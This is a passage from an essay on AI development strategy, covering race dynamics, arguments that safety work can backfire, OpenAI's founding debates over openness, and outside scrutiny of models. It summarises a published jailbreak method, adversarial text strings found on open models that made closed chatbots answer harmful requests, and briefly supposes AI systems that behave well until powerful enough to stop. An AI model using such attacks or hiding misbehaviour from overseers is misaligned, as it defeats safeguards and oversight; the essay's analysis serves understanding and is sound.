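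A careful newcomer reduces the overall risk only if its extra safety outweighs the risk added by more competition. Suppose that advanced AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if the existing leader builds it first and a 10 percent risk if the newcomer does, and that the newcomer has a 30 percent chance of winning. If its arrival changed nothing else, it would cut the overall risk by 3 points, from 20 percent to 17. But if the competition makes every developer hurry, and this adds more than 3 points to the risk whoever wins, the overall risk rises. A newcomer only slightly more careful than the leader, with a risk of 18 percent, would have to add less than 0.6 points to reduce the overall risk.

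The newcomer might also make its rivals safer, for instance by inventing a safety method that they adopt or making a promise that they would be embarrassed not to match. This could matter more than who wins. If such influence cuts everyone's risk by 4 points, entering the race can be worthwhile even for a company with little chance of winning. In September 2026, Altman backed giving independent evaluators access after Amodei had committed Anthropic to it, a modest example of this influence. But rivals can also make a company less safe, and concern about competitors had already led Anthropic to weaken its promise to pause.

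We can't measure these effects from history alone, because we can't observe the same decade without OpenAI or Anthropic. But people have repeatedly used this justification to start companies. People founded OpenAI partly because they didn't trust Google with advanced AI, former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic to focus on safety, and Musk later started xAI. Each founder could argue that the next developer would be worse. Even if they were all more careful than the alternatives, the field went from one clear leader to several well-funded rivals. So the case for building is weakest for a company that would turn another developer's comfortable lead into a close race. A company that joins when many rivals are already racing adds less pressure, though it also has less chance of winning.

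### The doomed rock climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that a safety researcher who stays out of the race can still do harm. They ask us to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her grip. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. With chalk she will climb higher before she falls, and the fall may kill her, so we shouldn't give it to her.

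Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the world is expected to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

The argument's conclusion is that we shouldn't provide safety measures. A "failure" here is, roughly, an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The argument isn't meant to cover measures like sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising them doesn't help them become more dangerous.

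The argument is stronger than it looks, even for someone who rejects the first premise. Suppose that without safety work, AI fails early, kills 10,000 people, and frightens everyone into giving it up. With safety work, AI either never fails or fails late and kills a million. Safety work then reduces expected deaths only if the chance of late failure is below 1 percent. If late failure would kill all eight billion people, the chance must be below 1 in 800,000.

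Cappelen and colleagues think safety is unlikely to become that reliable. Every safety measure depends at some point on people, such as programmers and regulators, and there is a limit to how reliable people can be. Near-perfect safety also requires precision, while a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. Using AI to improve safety doesn't remove the problem, because even if safety usually keeps ahead of danger, one period when it falls behind could be disastrous. Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, took a different view, telling Hunt that "there is no 'perfect' in the real world", only good enough and not good enough. That is a sensible way to run an engineering project, but what counts as good enough depends on how bad the worst failure could be.

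The numbers above are based on the assumption that an early failure stops AI development for good. This is doubtful, and it matters more than how reliable safety can become. Suppose instead that developers usually carry on after an early failure that kills 10,000 people. If they carry on without safety work, a late failure that kills a million is certain. With safety work, there is no early failure and the late one has a 50 percent chance of happening. Withholding safety work then leads to fewer expected deaths only if the early failure has more than a 51 percent chance of stopping AI development for good.

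Recent experience doesn't suggest such a high chance. The pauses that followed the attack on Hugging Face lasted only weeks. That attack killed nobody, and a disaster with 10,000 deaths would produce a much stronger reaction, but even Chernobyl didn't end nuclear power everywhere.

Cappelen and colleagues call several replies of this kind "holism" because the replies look beyond the first failure. One reply is that people learn from accidents. Cappelen and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too. This isn't convincing if only one climb matters. If the climber gets up after each small fall and always ends up on the same high ledge, refusing her chalk lower down only adds injuries along the way.

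They come close to granting this in another example. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack will be the larger one on the town, but obviously you should still save it. The authors reply that AI is less predictable than the terrorist. An early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one, and safety measures might bring the final disaster forward by making AI look safe and attracting investment. They accept that the net effect is complicated. That is a fair answer, but it is a much weaker claim than their original one that safety work is actively dangerous.

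Another reply is to reduce the harm from AI failures. The paper expresses doubt that people could contain a truly powerful system, but it accepts that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage. It compares them to handles fixed to a rock face, which make climbing safer and give a falling climber something to grab. Strict limits on what an AI system can reach on the internet might work this way. A company that relies on these limits may feel able to train a more powerful model, but they also reduce the harm the model can do when it misbehaves.

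The argument doesn't apply to a pause. A pause is a safety measure, but it doesn't let AI become more powerful before the first failure, at least while it lasts, so premise 3 is false of it. The authors say the policies that might follow from their conclusion include bans on certain kinds of AI research, restrictions on hardware, and a move away from some kinds of safety work. People who accept the argument therefore have more reason to work for a halt than to be careless, which makes the argument an objection to step 4.

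### Should anyone let accidents happen?

Cappelen and Hawthorne made a related argument with Simon Goldstein in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper on how humanity might survive advanced AI. They suggest that preventing small accidents could make a ban on dangerous research less likely, because accidents warn the public. They argue that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

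Sterri and Skjelbred replied to this paper in *Automation and Its Discontents*. They agree that humanity may need a long-lasting ban, and they find it intuitively appealing that accidents could bring one about. But they doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for a goal that may never be achieved and may prove unnecessary. They also doubt that this would work, because the accident would have to be frightening enough to unite governments but small enough to survive. Companies could call a small accident a fixable glitch, and a very large one might come too late. There may also be no warning at all if dangerous systems behave well until they are powerful enough not to need to.

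These objections are strong, and the ethical one also applies to withholding chalk from everyone else on the mountain. Sterri and Skjelbred's alternative faces some of the same criticism. They propose using anger about lost jobs to build an international labour movement against advanced AI. They say this might mean supporting faster automation in the short run, because slow automation would give workers time to adjust and governments time to make small concessions. They admit that mass unemployment could strengthen authoritarian politics and make international cooperation harder. They call the strategy ethically dubious, but they think it is less bad than relying on accidents because people generally accept that firms may replace workers with machines.

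It is difficult to use an accident to argue for safety if you did nothing to prevent it. People who have tried to make AI safe and can explain why they failed will be more credible when they ask for a ban. So even someone whose real aim is a halt has a reason to do, or at least support, honest safety work in the meantime.

### Safety techniques that sell

Safety research can also speed up AI development by making AI more useful. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the original model to produce answers that get high scores from the second model. This makes the original model more likely to follow instructions and less likely to produce something harmful. Sterri and Skjelbred say that this and other alignment techniques have arguably been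 crucial to making AI systems reliably useful, and therefore to their commercial success.

Whether such a technique helps overall depends on how much it shortens the time left for other safety research. Suppose it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 2 points, but the sales it makes possible bring advanced AI forward by a year. If other safety research would have cut the risk by 3 points in that year, the technique has raised the risk by a point overall. If it brings AI forward by only three months, the lost research would have cut the risk by 0.75 points, so the technique still lowers the risk overall. There is quite good evidence that human feedback helped to sell chatbots, but nobody knows how many months it took off the arrival of advanced AI. A technique that every company wanted for commercial reasons might also have appeared soon anyway.

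That last possibility is step 2 again, and it is more persuasive here than in the case of founding a company. Product teams had strong reasons to develop human feedback even if safety researchers had declined to. That is also a reason for charitable donors to fund something else. Companies will pay for methods that make a model follow instructions, because customers notice when it doesn't. They have less reason to pay for ways to detect whether a model is deceiving its developers, and less still for tools that would let a rival check that they have paused.

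Bostrom's differential technological development is a strategy for making this kind of choice, but it is hard to sort projects into protective and dangerous ones when the same method can be both. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how efforts to reduce AI risk can backfire, opens with its compiler's doubt that anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough to say whether a project does more good than harm. That doubt is reasonable for a broad category like alignment research, but less so for some particular projects. Better methods of verifying a pause, for example, would do little to make a chatbot more profitable, and they would help both people who want to pace AI and people who still hope to stop it.

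## Why was open research proposed as a response?

Some people who wanted to shape AI thought the best way was to do the research in public. OpenAI made this idea famous in December 2015, and its founders mainly wanted many people to have the technology. A few researchers had argued for open research years earlier, but mostly because they wanted outsiders to inspect the work.

### Open source as a form of inspection

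Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had little doubt that people would build machines much more intelligent than themselves this century. In his 2008 workshop paper *Open Source AI*, he argued that developers should publish their designs.

Hibbard proposed open research partly because of the risk of corruption. Politicians and company directors make decisions on behalf of other people, who need to know what these decision-makers are doing to notice when they serve themselves. He thought the designers of superhuman AI and the leaders who pay for it would in effect act for all of humanity, whether they liked it or not, and would be intensely tempted to abuse that position.

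Hibbard also wanted as many people as possible to look for errors. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped to design an AI and prove that it would stay friendly to people as it changed. The researcher Shane Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted to prove something about its intentions, but Hibbard pointed out that intentions exist in physical machinery too, so the same limit applies. He thought the next best thing to a proof was for many intelligent people to study the design for flaws. Even if somebody found a proof, he thought publishing it would be the best way to catch mistakes in it.

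His last reason was political. He expected a strenuous public debate about AI and thought people would be more cooperative if they and the experts they trusted could see the designs.

Hibbard knew that malicious or incompetent people could use the designs too. He expected well-meaning people to build better AIs first and use them to stop the harmful ones. That would take time, but he thought progress would be gradual and that democratic governments had more resources than anyone else. He accepted that secrecy had arguably worked for nuclear and biological weapons, but he thought it worked only because the elites who control those weapons would lose by using them, whereas an elite with a superhuman AI would benefit from using it.

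The corruption argument is good, but it supports transparency more than it supports open source, since inspectors could examine an AI design without giving everyone the means to build it. Hibbard's evidence that openness brings out the best in people was his own experience with Vis5D, a program for drawing scientific data in three dimensions. He called this evidence anecdotal, and nobody could do much harm with Vis5D.

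*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) combined the argument that AI development cannot be halted with a case for openness, three years before OpenAI existed. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt were working on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, so they had a stake in the case for openness. They imagined an "AGI Sputnik" moment, a breakthrough that would convince the public and policymakers that human-level AGI was close. Before that moment, they argued, a ban would fail because nobody can say where useful software ends and AGI begins. A dozen experts had recently held a workshop to devise tests for AGI and reached no definitive conclusions. After the breakthrough, they expected that some countries would want AGI too much to give it up, and that the technology would advance faster than diplomats could negotiate. The only exception they saw was a severe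 technical bottleneck after the breakthrough, which might leave time for treaties. They concluded that the practical question was how to guide AGI.

They admitted they had no rigorous argument that openness was the safer way to guide AI development. They distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone. They also cited Linus's law, a saying among programmers that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and thought a closed project would struggle to get criticism as good. They considered secrecy unreliable because outsiders can seize a secret project and its members can defect.

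Goertzel and Pitt admitted that terrorists might adapt an open project. They were somewhat reassured that terrorists make little use of dangerous knowledge that is already public, apparently because their members tend not to be skilled engineers. But they said nobody could estimate how much protection this gives. It presumably gives less when a developer releases a finished system, because running one takes much less skill than building one from published ideas.

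Hibbard repeated his case in *AI Development Should Be More Transparent* (2015), two months before OpenAI's launch. The following March he, Goertzel and others published an article and a petition for transparency. In *Transparent AGI* (2016), Goertzel reported that many commenters were alarmed at the idea of giving the general public access to AGI code. Others thought openness was futile because big companies would buy any small developer that made a breakthrough. Goertzel replied that some developers were already rich and so would not sell.

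The same month, Hibbard's *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explained more exactly what he hoped inspection would achieve. His model was the Volkswagen scandal, in which trade secrecy let the company misrepresent what its emissions software did, and car owners were furious when they found out. The AI outcome he feared most was a system that subtly persuades people while it talks to them, on behalf of whoever pays for the service. He thought people could resist such a system if they knew its purpose. He also worried that AI companies would capture their regulators because the subject is so complicated, and he thought an informed public could prevent this.

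Hibbard argued that the first human-level systems would need enormous computing resources, and that their owners would use the systems to earn money and buy more computing power. He therefore did not expect openness to give everyone an equally powerful AI. He wanted transparency because he thought a few large AIs would probably shape the world, while OpenAI's founders hoped openness would prevent that outcome.

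### From a "Manhattan Project" to OpenAI

Many of the founders' emails later became public, some through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI company. Altman asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, the researchers would be paid as they would be at a successful start-up, and the project would "aggressively support all regulation".

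Altman's email contains most of the inevitability argument in a few lines, but nothing about publishing research. He was concerned with who would own the technology and who would build it first. His comparison to the Manhattan Project even suggests secrecy rather than openness, since that project was secret.

Openness came up a month later, as something to decide case by case. On 24 June, Altman proposed that the project create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious, and Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The five would have "an ongoing conversation about what work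 should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied, "Agree on all".

Altman planned to make the exception for dangerous work more formal. In an email of 20 November, which OpenAI (2024) later published, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that could compromise the safety of humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Musk didn't comment on the rule in his reply. The email is evidence of what Altman planned, but not of what the final bylaws contained.

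In December the founders began working on the public announcement. Musk thought "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", and drafted an opening about spreading AI technology as broadly as possible so that its power would not be too concentrated. Altman's redraft kept both ideas.

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December as a non-profit with $1 billion in commitments from its funders. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote that AI might eventually match people at virtually every intellectual task and could do enormous good or damage. They wanted a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. They wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and that OpenAI would share any patents with the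 world.

OpenAI's founders assumed that AI progress would continue, but they did not say in public that nobody could stop it. Altman made the inevitability argument in a private email, and the founders made the case for openness in the announcement, so few readers in 2015 could have seen how they connected the two.

One sentence in OpenAI's announcement survives in two versions. On OpenAI's website, the founders say that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), a copy that the Future of Life Institute posted on the day of the launch, has "as is possible safely" instead of "as possible". The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the shorter wording on 17 December 2015, so OpenAI did not drop the safety condition years later. Nobody seems to have explained the difference.

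Some journalists reported a firmer promise than the founders had written. On the day of the launch, Higginbotham (2015) wrote in *Fortune* that the company would make any advances publicly available. Altman said much the same when the technology journalist Steven Levy interviewed him and Musk. According to the extracts in Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence. Altman said he expected it would, but that it would be open source and usable by everyone instead of only by Google. "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone," he said.

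### The reasons the founders gave

Much of the interview was about the idea that many AIs would keep one another in check. Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that just as most people are good and can together contain the bad ones, many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. He was worried about the alternative, a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

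Imagine 1,000 people with equally powerful AIs, of whom 10 want to do harm. The other 990 outnumber them 99 to 1, and Altman's argument looks strong. But it depends on three conditions:

- The AIs have to be about equally powerful. If one of the ten owns more computing power than everyone else combined, the published research won't help the others much.
- Defence can't be much harder than attack. If one person can release a virus that 990 people cannot stop, being outnumbered doesn't matter.
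- The AIs have to do what their users want, so somebody must already have solved the control problem.

Bostrom later questioned the argument, and Alexander thought open research would mainly help whichever developer was the most careless.

Musk had a partial answer to the control problem. Elektor, an electronics magazine, quoted him as hoping that AI would become an extension of each person, much as email and phone apps already are, instead of a large central intelligence that is "kind of an other". AI would then be about as good or as bad as the people using it. But publishing research doesn't make AI develop this way, because somebody still has to design it to stay an extension of its user.

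The founders also wanted to stop any one company, above all Google, from monopolising AI. In February 2016, Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That April, he drafted a reply to a newspaper columnist's request for comment, saying that the founders had started OpenAI to spread the power of AI widely and prevent a single company or person from controlling it.

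This aim differs from the balance between many AIs because it doesn't require more than one AI. If a non-profit ran a single powerful AI and let everyone use it on equal terms, no company would have a monopoly on the benefits, but there would be no second AI to stop the first if it went wrong. A developer could also break Google's monopoly by competing with it without publishing anything. Altman's email in May proposed a competitor but didn't mention publication.

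Openness would also attract researchers. Scientists build their reputations on published work, so the freedom to publish was something OpenAI could offer recruits besides money. Brockman wrote in February 2016 that the founding team earned $275,000 salaries plus some Y Combinator stock, while Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. Musk thought that OpenAI would lose to DeepMind unless it hired the best people in the world. But recruitment is a reason for openness only while a company needs help attracting researchers, and it would apply equally to a company whose work was making the world less safe.

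There is little support in the documents from 2015 and early 2016 for a further reason sometimes credited to the founders, that open work would make the risks of AI public and let outsiders judge them. Brockman and Sutskever invited other institutions to collaborate but did not ask anyone to check OpenAI's work. Outside scrutiny does not appear as a reason for openness in the founders' published emails from those months or in the passages of the interview that Alexander and Elektor quoted. Even if Musk or Altman promised elsewhere to announce any danger they found, OpenAI would still have decided what counted as a danger. Hibbard, by contrast, wanted outsiders to be able to find dangers that the developer had missed or was hiding.

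Publication would have allowed some scrutiny, since anyone can criticise a paper. But Altman told Levy that "if you take it and repurpose it you don't have to share that". A company could combine OpenAI's published work with its own secret improvements, and outsiders would see only the part that OpenAI had published. Some open-source licences require people who distribute a modified program to release their changes, and a similar condition would have suited Hibbard's aims better.

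The founding group also had few people whose job was to consider the public's interest in AI. Lashinsky (2015) noted in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines* that his colleague Higginbotham had lamented the many technology celebrities and the absence of policymakers and consumer advocates. Altman's June plan had the same gap, since all five people who would decide how to use AI for the good of the world were wealthy technology entrepreneurs.

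### What they wrote in private

On 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded Altman, Brockman and Sutskever an email from someone whose name is redacted. The sender linked to Alexander's essay and warned that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might make the world more dangerous.

Sutskever replied within the hour. He accepted that open research would be dangerous if AI would improve explosively once it reached a certain level (a hard takeoff) and if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. Publishing everything would then make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to "start being less open" as it came closer to building AI. He explained that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".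 For the time being, he thought sharing everything was definitely the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Under Sutskever's definition, a company that published nothing could still be open if it shared the benefits of its AI widely enough. This would prevent the monopoly on benefits that the founders wanted to avoid, but it would not help create a balance between many AIs, because nobody else would know how to build an AI.

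Sutskever's plan to stop publishing later is also weakest in the scenario he was answering. A company can't take back what it has already published. If that is nine-tenths of what advanced AI requires, an unscrupulous rival has only a tenth left to discover. And if the final stage takes weeks, the company may not realise in time that it should stop publishing. The plan works better if progress near the end is slow and easy to recognise, but his worry about openness is also least serious in that case.

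Brockman described a milder limit on openness in draft answers to a *Wired* fact checker's questions for an article about OpenAI. He sent the draft to Musk on 21 March 2016. It said that giving the research away was the best approach in the short term, but that in the longer term it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Either way, OpenAI would give away the benefits of all its research. Brockman still thought that many agents of similar ability could keep a bad actor in check, but he didn't claim to have all the answers. Musk replied "Sounds good" to the draft.

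### Were the limits hidden?

One reading of these documents is that the founders misled the public. Altman told Levy that everything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, with no exception for dangerous work. Yet he had already proposed deciding case by case in June, and three weeks before the launch he had planned a rule for withholding dangerous technology. Sutskever's remark about recruitment makes this look worse, because it suggests that researchers joined partly for an openness the founders expected to reduce. His email was public by 6 March 2024, when Willison (2024) quoted it on his blog, more than eight years after Sutskever sent it.

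The other reading is that openness was always conditional, and that the founders said so in carefully chosen words. Their announcement encouraged researchers to publish but did not require it, and put a good outcome for humanity above any particular method. The copy with the word "safely" fits this reading, though it is only one word in an uncertain text. Brockman's answers fit it better. He wrote them for a magazine three months after the launch, so he was willing to state the limits publicly. A promise to publish a dangerous technology whatever the consequences would also have been reckless, and a sensible reader might have assumed an exception.

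Both readings are partly right, because the documents describe two different limits on openness. The first was an exception for dangerous technology, which Altman planned in November and Brockman was willing to tell *Wired* about. The company could make that exception and still publish nearly everything else for decades. Sutskever's limit was much broader. He expected the company to share less of its science as it approached its goal, whether or not a particular result was dangerous. A careful reader of the announcement could have guessed at the exception, but had no reason to expect that openness was temporary.

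Altman's remark to Levy is hard to defend on either reading. People simplify in interviews, but he made the point twice, and Levy had asked specifically about AI that surpasses human intelligence, the case in which the founders' private limits mattered most.

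## Does publishing research lead to useful outside scrutiny?

Outside scrutiny, which Hibbard wanted and OpenAI's founders didn't ask for in 2015, has become a common argument for openness. It works only if four things happen:

1. A developer releases information.
2. Someone outside has the skill, time and equipment to examine it.
3. That person finds something the developer missed or kept quiet.
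4. Someone with the power to act on the finding does so.

Open publication helps mostly with the first step, and outsiders can sometimes manage without publication. In Hibbard's example, the Volkswagen scandal, outsiders had not seen the software. Researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars with measuring equipment on board and reported in 2014 that the cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to approve its new models.

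A weak step can also cancel the benefit of a strong one. Suppose a company publishes everything, but there is only a 20 percent chance that anyone competent looks for a particular flaw, a 50 percent chance that they then find it, and a 30 percent chance that somebody then fixes it. The chance of a fix is 3 percent. Now suppose the company publishes nothing and instead shows 40 percent of its material to inspectors. They have a 90 percent chance of looking for the flaw, the same 50 percent chance of finding it if it is in the material they see, and an 80 percent chance of getting it fixed. The chance of a fix is then about 14 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the amount published is a poor measure of scrutiny.

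### Outsiders speed up the dangerous work too

Bostrom (2016) examines this argument in the section "Openness promoting wider engagement" of *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. The argument starts from the fact that outside experts can't make a secret AI system safer. Bostrom replies that they can't make it more capable either. If openness helps safety and capability work equally, it just makes everything happen sooner.

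Suppose safety researchers need 12 more years to solve the control problem and developers need 10 to build advanced AI. If openness makes both groups 25 percent faster, the solution takes 9.6 years and advanced AI takes 8, so the solution still comes too late. If openness makes safety researchers 50 percent faster and developers only 20 percent faster, the solution takes 8 years and arrives about four months before advanced AI. In this example, openness helps safety only if it speeds up safety work more than capability work.

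Bostrom gives two reasons why publishing research might lead to useful outside scrutiny. The first is that developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability. A model either solves a maths problem or fails, so its developers soon learn how capable it is. But a model that has never caused a disaster may be safe, or may not have had the opportunity to cause one. Optimism and groupthink therefore distort judgements about safety more, and outsiders can correct those judgements. He suggests a parallel with the debate over making flu viruses more transmissible to study them, in which epidemiologists questioned the judgement of the flu researchers.

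His other reason is that safety is a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they pay for it. Companies have a strong commercial motive to improve their models' performance. Academics and charities have less to gain from that, so they may spend a larger share of their effort on safety.

Bostrom has doubts about both the premise and the second reason. Outsiders may prefer capability work because it is more fun or a better way to show off their skill. If a developer is unusually altruistic, opening the project could bring in people who care less about safety than the insiders do. He adds that most groups will consider themselves unusually altruistic whether or not they are, so this exception could easily become an excuse for secrecy.

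Bostrom makes a seemingly more damaging point elsewhere in the paper, that safety researchers would probably share most of their work anyway. A general move towards openness therefore helps them less than it helps capability researchers, who have more to reveal. Safety work may also be harder to divide among many people. Both points suggest that openness could favour capability research over safety research, though Bostrom doesn't estimate by how much.

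The argument about self-deception still seems right, but it supports having some independent critics, and a few good ones might be enough.

### What different disclosures give away

Developers can release different things, and some are much more useful to critics than to competitors.

| What the developer releases | What a scrutineer gains | What a competitor gains |
|---|---|---|
| Research methods | The chance to check the reasoning and repeat the experiments | Ideas it would otherwise have to discover |
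| Code | The chance to find errors in how the developer trained or tested a system | Working software that saves engineering time |
| Weights | A model to test without permission and study from the inside | A finished model to run and modify without paying to train it |
| Safety techniques | The chance to try to defeat the safeguards and suggest better ones | Cheaper safety, and sometimes a more useful product |
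| Capabilities | Warning of what is coming, and claims to check | Knowledge of how far ahead or behind it is |
| Plans | Promises to hold the developer to | A view of what its rival will do next |

Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He generally welcomes openness about goals and plans too. He has mixed views on openness about capabilities, because in some models it intensifies competition. He worries most about sharing methods and code, though less so while advanced AI is still far off.

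A government deciding whether to intervene mostly needs to know about capabilities and plans, and a competitor couldn't learn how to build anything from those. Bostrom notes that openness about capabilities would help a government see when to take over an AI project, while open code would make a takeover harder by spreading the technology around the world. Open publication could therefore strengthen the first step but weaken the fourth.

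When a developer discloses only capabilities and plans, outsiders have to trust its account. Open weights let anyone test the model and publish the results without asking the developer for permission.

What people want a developer to disclose also depends on what they fear, so people who all say they support transparency may ask for different things. Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, a newsletter post by a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, observes that people worried about an explosion in AI capabilities want to know about unreleased models. The researcher worries more about concentrated power and wants the whole training process open so that many people can learn to build AI. Others might want to examine the model that predicts which answers people prefer, to see whose values it favours.

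### How much do companies disclose?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company says who tested its model before release. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the researchers used AI agents to search for documents, then reviewed what the agents found.

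The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from the method. The researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. They also added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) therefore advises caution about the comparison. But some of the decline was real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

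Companies that release their models' weights do not necessarily disclose much else. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. Their closed competitors Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI averaged about 40, judging by Wan and colleagues' group averages. This comparison is a little unfair to the open developers, because outsiders can use the weights to learn things the companies haven't disclosed. But the weights can't easily be used to find out where the training data came from or what the company plans to do.

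Companies often published evaluations of their models without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used. A model that has already seen the questions can score highly by reproducing memorised answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on tests of responsible behaviour.

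The index measures only the first of the four steps, so a company could score 100 even if nobody read its reports. A company with a low score might still have excellent private inspectors.

### What have outsiders learned from open models?

People can use a model without being able to inspect it. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, as a paid service, so users could send it text but couldn't see its parameters. The mathematician Giansiracusa called this arrangement "application open but research closed" in *In the Name of Openness* (2022). Meta later offered researchers a similar model to download, along with the training code and a daily log of how its staff had trained it.

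Giansiracusa preferred Meta's approach, partly because he thought nobody could keep a technology secret forever, so it was better to study it and learn to regulate it. This is the inevitability argument applied to secrecy, and it has the same weakness. Even if secrecy can't last forever, keeping a model private for three years may give its developer enough time to fix its worst faults.

There is good evidence that outsiders can use open models to find flaws in closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of odd-looking text that would make a chatbot answer harmful requests. They used open models because the search required access to the models' parameters. When they tried the strings on closed models, the attacks succeeded up to 84 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but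 only about 2 percent of the time against Anthropic's Claude.

The researchers told the companies before publishing, so all four steps could happen. But they also released code that others could use for attacks. A company that runs its own chatbot can add a filter for everyone overnight. Releasing a model's weights makes its flaws easier to find but harder to fix everywhere, because the developer can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

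Even open models are usually missing important parts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the full information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without that information, an outsider who finds a strange behaviour may be unable to trace its cause. The report also describes a more complete release, in which a Swiss public consortium published a model's weights, data and training code.

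Hardware is another obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla's configuration for running Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, needs at least 64 specialised chips. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, a 30-day month would cost about $138,000. A university group could pay a hosting company much less for the model's answers, but it would lose much of the benefit of having the weights.

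Far more people may be free to inspect a model than will inspect it. Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call* suggests that Meta's Llama might be less unsafe than OpenAI's models because "a million eyeballs" could inspect it. But most of the people who could inspect the model want to use it, and few have the skill or time to look for dangers.

### Does open software have its flaws found sooner?

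The comparison with eyeballs comes from open-source software, where researchers have tested it for longer, with mixed results. Guido Schryen's *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (2009) compared published vulnerabilities in 17 widely used programs and found no significant difference in severity between the open and closed ones. Such comparisons are hard to interpret, because a long list of published flaws may mean that a program has many flaws or that people are good at finding them.

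*Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009), by Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams, found that in the Linux kernel, the core of an open-source operating system, files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. This counts against the idea that having many contributors is enough to make code safe, though it doesn't prove that extra developers cause flaws, since complicated files probably have more of both. People who change code may also be too busy with their own additions to review everyone else's.

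The best-known failure of open inspection is Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of websites used to protect private data. Anyone could read the code, but the flaw remained in released versions for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

More recently, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Firefox is an open-source web browser that people have been able to inspect for more than two decades, so human reviewers had evidently missed a lot. But if AI can review code this well, the shortage of skilled reviewers may matter less in future, which would be a new argument for openness. Attackers can use the same kind of tools, although OpenAI gave only approved security customers access to this one. Whether open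 code becomes safer therefore depends on whether defenders find and patch flaws before attackers find them.

AI models are also harder to inspect than ordinary programs. A programmer can find and fix a mistake in OpenSSL by reading the code, but nobody can read a model's billions of parameters that way. Outsiders mostly have to run experiments, and the usual fix is more training, which may cause new problems. So even if "many eyes" worked well for software, it would work less well for AI until researchers understand much better what happens inside models.

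### Laws that require disclosure

Governments can require companies to disclose information without making them publish their research.

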